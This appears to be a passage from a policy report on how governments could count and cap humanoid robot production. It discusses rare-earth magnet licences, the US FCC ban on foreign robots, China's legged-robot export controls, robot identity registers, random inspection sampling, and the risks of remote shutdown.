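Auditors can narrow the gap by balancing the accounts for several parts at once, because a hidden factory needs complete sets of parts. Suppose 3% of the reducers are missing but only 400 of the 40,000 onboard computers. The missing parts would make at most 400 robots of the usual design. To make more, the violator would have to use a different computer, which is possible but adds work. The method fails if the violator is a government that controls all the suppliers' records, since it can falsify them to make every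 account balance.

### What China's rare-earth licences achieved

China has imposed the largest recent controls on an industrial material that robots need. Since 4 April 2025, exporters have needed licences for seven rare-earth elements and for magnets that contain them. China introduced the licences in response to American tariffs, not to count robots, but they show what a government can learn about a material and how buyers react.

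Within China, the government asks companies for almost all the data a material balance would require. *China increases scrutiny over rare earth magnets with new tracking system* reports that magnet producers had to start submitting their trading volumes and clients' names in June 2025. The system also covers mining, smelting, recycling and trade, according to SMM's *Rare Earth Product Traceability System Mandated from June 1* (2025). *China Issues New Rules to Tighten Rare Earth Management* (Xu, 2025) describes rules from that August that require producers to upload their product flows every month. The Northern Miner's *China extends rare earth controls to imports* adds that the reports include imported material and are due by the tenth of the month. No independent audit seems to have tested whether the reports are accurate.

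China's government has been able to steer exports. Hsiao (2026), in *China's magnet exports hit record highs*, finds that total magnet exports reached a record in the first half of 2026 even as China limited sales to the United States and Japan. In August, China sent the United States 512 tonnes, 20% less than in July (MiningMX, *China rare earth exports to US fall ahead of summit*, 2026). Japan received about 212 tonnes that month, 17% less than a year earlier, after a 52% fall in July (China Economic Review, *Japan’s rare earth imports see continued decline as China’s trade limits continue*, 2026). In September, total exports rose to 6,165 tonnes and American purchases recovered to 604 tonnes, but Japan's fell to 172 (최, *중 희토류 영구자석 수출 EU·미국 늘리고 일본은 19% 감축*).

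Magnets would be a poor way to count robots because humanoids use such a small share of the supply. On the rough assumption that each contains three kilograms of magnets, the 100,000 humanoids China expects to make in 2026 would need 300 tonnes, about 5% of the magnets China exported in September alone. An error of a few percent in the records could therefore hide the magnets used in all of these robots.

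The controls seriously harmed other industries. At first companies needed a licence for every shipment, and the delays halted parts of the car industry, according to Business Recorder's *China issues first batch of streamlined rare earth export licences*. In April 2025 Elon Musk complained that the controls had also affected production of the Optimus robot, according to Tom's Hardware. In December 2025 China began to issue licences that cover a named customer for a year, but European companies were still complaining of long delays and a lack of transparency (Reuters' *China Issues First Batch of Expanded Rare-Earth Licenses*).

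China had planned to track its materials further. Rules announced in October 2025 would have covered products containing even traces of certain rare earths (Bloomberg's *China Formalizes Rare Earth Curbs Suspension After Trade Truce* (2025)) and goods made abroad with Chinese materials or technology (China Briefing's *How Will China’s Rare Earth Export Controls Impact Industries and Businesses?* (2025)). China suspended the rules a month later in a trade truce, and in November 2026 extended the suspension to 10 January 2027 (The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026)). The April 2025 licensing rules remain in force, so the government can learn who buys a magnet, but it has much less power to find out which machine the magnet ends up in.

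Buyers quickly looked for ways round the controls. At first, magnets needed a licence but finished motors did not, so some carmakers considered having their motors built in China. A related ban suggests that middlemen would also help buyers avoid controls. After China stopped selling antimony, a metal used in flame retardants and ammunition, to the United States in December 2024, American imports of antimony oxide from Thailand and Mexico jumped, and some of it was probably Chinese. China has suspended that ban too, although VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) notes that its general licensing rules still apply and that sales to the American military remain illegal.

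### New suppliers and new designs

The usual objection to controls on parts is that they create scarcity, which raises prices and attracts new suppliers, eventually removing the chokepoint. In the first ten months of 2026, China earned 46% more from exports of rare-earth ores, metals and compounds than a year earlier, while shipping 9% less, according to The Tribune's *China's rare earth export value surges 46.4 pc to USD 584.3 million* (2026). Revenue per tonne therefore rose 60%, though part of the increase may come from a different mix of products.

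New supply has still been slow to arrive. A broker's analysis cited by Mining Technology (2026), made six months after China suspended its wider controls, found limited progress in reducing the world's dependence on China. In July 2025 the American company MP Materials agreed with the Pentagon to build a second magnet plant. The plant should open in 2028 and bring the company's capacity to 10,000 tonnes a year, less than China exports in two months.

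Reducers seem to follow a similar timetable. calypsoresearch estimates that a new maker needs about five years to meet industrial standards, including 18 to 24 months to approve the steel for the flexible cup. Existing makers can grow faster. Leaderdrive was opening a plant in 2026 to make 500,000 reducers a year. Robot makers might instead switch to a newer design that combines flat, disc-shaped motors with cycloidal reducers, which Roland Berger expects to mature in one to three years.

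If a violator's hidden robots would double in number every year, a delay of one to three years would leave it with between a half and an eighth as many at any given date. Inspectors could use that time to search, and a new reducer plant full of precision grinders should be easier to find than an assembly line. The delay could be much shorter for a company that copies Unitree's planetary joints, because those joints are already on sale.

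Higher prices alone would not stop a violator. According to Roland Berger, robot makers already pay two to three times as much for critical parts when American rules and export controls push them away from Chinese suppliers. Even if a $30,000 parts bill tripled, the extra $60,000 would be less than a third of the price of Plan A's $200,000 permit.

A violator could also stockpile parts before the controls begin. At the 2024 rate of output, a government that quietly bought 5% of the world's harmonic reducers for three years would have 300,000. At 25 per robot, that is enough for 12,000 humanoids, about as many as the world made in 2025. Auditors who started a balance afterwards would not find these parts missing unless they could also reconstruct the earlier sales.

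## Controlling sale, import and use instead of manufacture

A robot built from stockpiled parts is of little use until somebody sells it, ships it or switches it on, and most product rules apply at those points. A government has no power over a foreign factory, but it can refuse to let the factory's products in. It already has customs officers and a procedure for approving anything that contains a radio. Police can check whether a car is legal from its number plate, without knowing which plant made it.

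In 2026 the United States and China both adopted or proposed rules of this kind for robots. None caps the number of robots, because both governments were concerned with security, safety and trade. But they give some idea of how well a government could count robots without entering a factory.

### The American ban on new foreign robots

On 28 July 2026 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American regulator of radio and telecommunications, added "foreign-produced advanced robotic devices" to its Covered List of equipment that poses an unacceptable security risk. According to the official notice (FCC, 2026), the commission may not authorise new equipment on the list, and every applicant must certify that its product isn't on it. Most electronic devices need this authorisation before anyone can import, market or sell them, so the ban required no new agency or border check. The ban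 began one day after national security agencies sent the commission their decision.

The agencies' reasons were that the country depended too much on foreign robots and that foreign governments might "remotely commandeer" the machines or use them to spy on Americans. The ban applies to every foreign country, but the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* (2026) says that China is widely understood to be the target.

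The FCC (2026) gives humanoids and four-legged robots as examples in a fact sheet, but the legal definition is much broader. According to Tom's Hardware's *FCC robot ban covers any ground robot over 4.4 pounds*, it covers ground robots that weigh more than 4.4 pounds (two kilograms) including the dock, sense their surroundings, and have a network link of at least 200 kilobits a second. This includes some robot vacuum cleaners but would seem to exclude a humanoid with no network link.

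The ban can apply to American companies too. Compliance Gate's *FCC Bans on Imported Robots* (2026) reports that a product is "foreign-produced" if it fails the test for a "domestic end product" in federal purchasing rules. To pass, a product must normally undergo final manufacture in the United States, and American components must make up more than 65% of its component costs. By the McKinsey estimate in the previous section, actuators make up 40 to 60% of the cost of a humanoid's parts, so a humanoid whose actuators were all imported would fail. Semafor reports that many American makers still use Chinese components or do some assembly abroad. They can ask the Department of War for an exemption.

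The ban would be a poor way to count robots, because every robot of the same model shares one authorisation from the commission. Companies may still import any number of robots of the models approved before the ban. A waiver lets them keep updating the software on those models until at least 1 January 2029, according to *准入式贸易管控*, an analysis by a Chinese law firm (蒋, 熊 and 叶, 2026). The ban also does not cover robots that people already own or anything the federal government buys. Robot parts can still enter the country, because the list's entry for robots, unlike its entry for drones, does not include critical components.

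The commission therefore learns which new models companies want to sell, and customs officers can count the robots that cross the border. Neither learns how many robots American factories build, including those that companies keep for themselves.

### China's export licences

China will require licences for some robot exports from 29 December 2026. IT之家's *商务部、海关总署对部分腿式机器人相关物项实施出口管制* (2026) prints the full announcement. A robot needs a licence if it meets any one of the conditions in the table, which are looser for robots with wheels on their legs.

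| Characteristic | Legged robots | Robots with wheeled legs |
|---|---|---|
| Weight at rated load, with battery | 80 kg or more | 80 kg or more |
| Weight at rated load, without battery | 65 kg or more | 65 kg or more |
| Works reliably at | 55 °C or above, or −30 °C or below | The same |
| Radio-set or satellite communication | Any | Any |
| Top speed | 20 km/h or more | 25 km/h or more |
| Range | 15 km or more | 25 km or more |
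| Longest jump | 60 cm or more | 100 cm or more |
| Highest obstacle it can climb | 30 cm or more | 80 cm or more |

Most humanoids will still need no licence, because the announcement excludes robots with one or two legs unless someone could combine them into a controlled machine. Head Topics' *China Tightens Export Controls on Advanced Robots Including Four-Legged Robot Dogs* also describes this exclusion as a broad exemption for finished humanoids. A humanoid on a wheeled base has no legs, so it is outside the definition. The ministry says it is concerned about military work such as reconnaissance and bomb disposal, according to Global Times' *China to impose export controls on certain legged robots* (2026).

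The rule on joints is also narrow. It covers only complete actuators that are specially designed for a controlled robot and exceed both 200 newton-metres of torque and 100 newton-metres per kilogram. (Two hundred newton-metres is about the twist from a 20-kilogram weight on the end of a one-metre bar.) The rules on software and know-how are much wider and apply to every kind of legged robot. They cover four types of software, including operating systems and training systems, and ten technologies, including the design of dexterous hands.

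The ministry will learn from licence applications how many controlled robots leave China and who buys them. Exporters of robots that fall just short of the thresholds must declare them as uncontrolled and state their specifications, and customs will hold the shipment if it doubts the figures. A robot with a top speed of 19 km/h would therefore still leave a record. But a maker might limit the speed in software and let the buyer remove the limit later, and the paperwork wouldn't show this.

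Tariff codes may give the government another way to count exports of ordinary humanoids. China's 2026 tariff schedule gives "intelligent bionic robots" their own category, according to Pandaily's *China Adds Multiple New Robot Tariff Codes in 2026 Tariff Adjustment* (2025), so customs could count humanoids separately if they belong in that category. But export records don't include robots that stay in China, where companies install most of the world's humanoids.

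### A number for every robot

China is also building a register of individual robots, which is much closer to what a cap would need. In May 2026 a standards committee under the industry ministry launched a platform that gives each humanoid a 29-character code. The code has two characters for the country of origin, four for the maker, six for the model and 17 for the individual robot, according to 人民網's *人型ロボットに「統一ID」が導入* (2026). The committee's standard requires every humanoid sold or used in China to be on file. A repairer who replaces a key part must get permission, reattach the code and retest the robot.

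By early June the platform had assigned codes to more than 28,000 robots from over 100 companies, according to *人形机器人拥有“身份证” 行业探索全生命周期管理* (周, 2026). If output was steady through the first half of the year, that is roughly 60% of the humanoids made since the start of 2025 by the ministry's production figures, or 80% by Counterpoint's much lower figures. A complete register would show which figures are right.

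Two further proposals would make the codes harder to avoid. In November the ministry published draft measures that would give every robot, including industrial arms, a code. IT之家's *工信部就机器人“身份证”暂行办法征求意见，全品类机器人“一机一码”* (2026) notes that the underlying national standard is formally voluntary but becomes binding in practice once a regulation cites it. In December the ministry proposed a mandatory ethics standard for humanoids. It mostly concerns privacy and emotional dependence, but Global Times reports that it would also require a unique, tamper-proof identifier in each robot. According to IT之家's *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求*, the ministry was still asking for comments, from 3 to 9 December, on whether to begin work on the standard.

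To enforce a cap, the authority would have to issue the identifiers itself. Suppose a company has permits for 10,000 robots. The authority gives it 10,000 identifiers, and the company assigns one to each new robot when the robot first works. The company engraves the identifier on the frame and stores it in a chip, along with a secret digital key. The register records the model, the date, the owner and the address, and the owner reports any sale, move or scrapping, as with a car.

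An inspector who comes across the robot reads the identifier and looks it up. Anyone can copy an engraved number, so the inspector's device also sends the chip a random message. The chip signs the message with its secret key, and the device checks the signature against the register, so a robot with a copied number but no key fails the check.

Someone who extracted the key could still give many robots the same identity, and inspectors would be unlikely to see two of the copies. If a million robots included 10,000 pairs, each pair sharing an identity, and inspectors checked 2,000 robots at random, they would have about a 4% chance of finding both robots in at least one pair. Comparing each robot's location with its registered address would work much better, because at least one robot in each pair would probably be somewhere else.

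Repairs create another loophole. If the chip sits in the main computer, an owner can falsely report that the computer has failed, get a replacement for the original robot, and put the old computer in an undeclared robot. To prevent this, the authority would need to collect and destroy the old chips.

### Drones and optical discs

The United States already requires something similar of drones. Most drones that owners have to register must broadcast an identifier, their position and speed, and the position of the pilot's controls. Anyone nearby can receive the signal on a suitable phone, but only the authorities can look up the owner. Makers build the transmitter into new drones, and owners of older ones can attach a small module.

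The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had planned to enforce the rule on pilots from September 2023, but waited until March 2024 because modules were scarce. It does not seem to have published a national compliance rate. In June 2024 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that police forces often knew little about the system, and that the FAA had no date for giving them a direct way to look up owners. Between October 2022 and June 2024 the FAA announced about $340,000 in fines against 27 people for drone violations of all kinds, in a country with several hundred thousand registered owners. By the deterrence inequality, penalties this rare would do little to deter a careless owner.

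The drone system also shows how hard it is to design a register that counts machines. A recreational owner can list several drones under one registration number and move one broadcast module between them. The broadcasts don't have to carry a digital signature, so a cheap transmitter can imitate a drone that isn't there. A robot register could avoid both weaknesses if each robot had its own built-in signing chip.

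Optical discs are an older precedent that involved factories. In 1994 the electronics company Philips and IFPI, the record industry's international trade body, introduced one code to identify the machine that made a CD's master recording and another to identify the mould that pressed the disc. An investigator who bought a pirated CD could read the codes with a magnifying glass and trace the disc to a plant. Hong Kong made licences and codes compulsory for disc factories in 1998, and Malaysia and Taiwan passed similar laws soon afterwards.

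IFPI estimated that in 2004, ten years after the codes appeared, pirates sold 1.2 billion music discs, about a third of all those sold worldwide. IFPI is a trade body and has a reason to choose a high estimate, and nobody knows what the figure would have been without the codes. Some plants scraped the codes off their moulds, though laboratories could sometimes still match a disc to a mould by tiny marks in the plastic. Other plants moved to countries with weaker laws. Pirates also began copying music onto blank recordable discs, which needed a computer but no pressing plant.

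The codes were most useful against licensed plants that made pirated discs on the side. Investigators could not use them to work out how many discs a plant had pressed, because every disc from a mould carried the same code. Robot identifiers would improve on this, but robot assembly already resembles the later stage of disc piracy, when pirates no longer needed a distinctive factory.

### Checking robots in use

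A register contains only the robots that somebody has reported, so inspectors also need to look for robots that aren't in it. They can learn a lot from a fairly small random sample. If a share s of all robots is unregistered, the chance that n randomly chosen robots include none of them is

(1 − s)ⁿ.

If inspectors check 2,000 robots and find none unregistered, they can say with 95% confidence that the unregistered share is below 0.15%, or 1,500 in a million. If the share were 0.15%, a sample of 2,000 would have a 5% chance of containing no unregistered robots. This limit is approximately three divided by the sample size.

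| Robots checked, none unregistered | Upper limit on unregistered share | In a million robots | In 80 million robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 | 800,000 |
| 2,000 | 0.15% | 1,500 | 120,000 |
| 20,000 | 0.015% | 150 | 12,000 |
| 160,000 | 0.0019% | 19 | 1,500 |

The limit on the share depends on the sample size and hardly at all on how many robots exist. The last column uses Plan A's cap for the United States.

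If one of the 2,000 robots turned out to be unregistered, the upper limit on the unregistered share would rise to about 0.24%. If inspectors recognised only half of the unregistered robots they met, because the rest had convincing false identities, finding none would show only that the share was below 0.3%.

Making the sample random is much harder. Inspectors can't draw it from the register, which lists only registered robots. They would have to choose places and times at random and check whatever robots they found. Robots also come in groups. If inspectors check 100 robots at each of 20 warehouses, and each owner has registered either all of its robots or none, they have made only 20 independent checks. Finding no unregistered robots would then show only that fewer than about 14% of such warehouses are breaking the rules.

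Robots that never leave a closed factory or a storeroom cannot appear in the sample. Suppose a million registered robots work in streets, shops and warehouses that inspectors can enter, while 50,000 unregistered ones work in locked plants. Inspectors could find no unregistered robots in any sample, even though almost 5% of all robots are unregistered. Estimates from serial numbers fail for the same reason. The hidden robots may also be the most important, because a violator who wants robots to build more robots would keep them in a factory.

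Inspectors could reduce this problem if they could legally enter randomly chosen workplaces, including military ones. Random searches of homes would be much harder to justify, and many household robots would probably go unchecked until they needed a repair or an update.

### Activation and remote shutdown

Software activation could let an authority count some robots that inspectors never see. Each robot would start only after a licensing server sent it a digital permit for its own chip. If the permit expired after, say, 30 days, the robot would have to contact the server again. The authority would then have a running count of the robots in use, including those in locked plants, and could stop a robot by refusing to renew its permit.

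Remote locking can work against people who didn't make the machine. In 2022 Russian troops took farm machinery worth nearly $5 million from a dealer in the occupied Ukrainian city of Melitopol. Some of it travelled more than 1,000 kilometres to Chechnya, where the thieves found that someone had locked it remotely, though they could still have sold it for parts.

A manufacturer can get around the lock more easily than a thief, because it can build robots without one or replace the locked computer with another. The permit system would therefore detect owners who evaded the rules with ordinary robots, but not a manufacturer that had planned a secret fleet from the start.

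In *Why we need to regulate non-state use of arms*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell suggests related controls for small civilian drones that people might convert into weapons. Every maker would have to identify its customers, build kill switches into the hardware, and use geofencing, which keeps a machine out of forbidden areas. Russell argues that nobody can stop the software from spreading, so governments have to control the machines. He accepts that they can't prevent people from making small numbers of weapons, but wants to stop groups from assembling swarms large enough to kill tens of thousands of people.

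These controls would also create a new way to attack robots. An intruder who took over the licensing server could stop every robot that depended on it, and one who could also send updates might be able to direct them. The RAND researchers worried about this kind of mass hijacking. In a smaller case, someone reportedly gained remote access to as many as 7,000 home robots, according to K&L Gates' *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026).

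If 80 million robots held 30-day permits with evenly spread renewal dates, about 2.7 million permits would expire every day. An ordinary fault that took the renewal server down for a day could stop that many robots, some of them in hospitals, unless they had renewed early. Longer permits would reduce this risk, but the authority's count of robots would be less current and it would take longer to stop violators.

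A system that tracks every robot would also give the authority running it a lot of information about the people nearby. American drone pilots challenged the broadcast of their positions in court and lost in 2022. Robots could reveal far more, because they carry cameras and microphones into homes and workplaces. Revelli argues in *Every connected robot is a dual-use device* that such a system serves whoever controls it at the time. He gives the example of Tehran's surveillance cameras, which someone else used to track the Iranian leadership's guards. Revelli has an interest in the argument because he runs a company that sells robots as a safer alternative, but the risk exists regardless of his products.

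A government could abuse remote shutdown by stopping the robots in a newspaper's printing plant, or in every business in a rebellious province, without sending any police. A country that made most of the world's robots could threaten to stop its customers' factories during a trade dispute. The United States gave a related fear as a reason for its ban, so it seems unlikely to accept a shared system through which China could stop American robots, and China would presumably object to giving the United States the same power.

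A more modest design would activate each robot only once, at first use. The authority could count new robots without being able to follow them or switch them off. It would not know when someone had scrapped a robot or moved it abroad, but a limit on production doesn't require that information. This design seems to offer most of the benefit for counting lawful production with much less danger.

### Companies, importing countries and robot-making states

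Controls on sale and use should work best against companies that want ordinary customers. A maker of unregistered robots would have to find buyers willing to go without repairs, updates, insurance and resale, and any of those buyers might report the maker. A private owner with a few illegal robots could use them only out of sight. The government would still need checks and penalties, which the drone system has mostly lacked.

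Export controls could also restrain many governments, because most countries make few or no humanoids. China dominates the supply, so it could refuse export licences to limit how many robots most other countries obtain. *China imposes export controls on certain robots and related technology*, a Reuters report in The Standard, suggests that the new rules may signal that China intends to use this dominance as leverage. Some robots would still get past the limit, as chips have got past American controls, and importing countries would have a strong reason to buy parts and assemble the robots themselves.

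These controls are harder to enforce on China and the United States, because each can build its own robots. Other countries could check some of what they report by comparing it with import records. If China reported exporting 50,000 robots and the importing countries recorded only 40,000, inspectors could ask where the rest were. But each government runs its own customs service and its own register, so it could build extra robots for military depots and state factories without registering, selling, exporting or licensing them.
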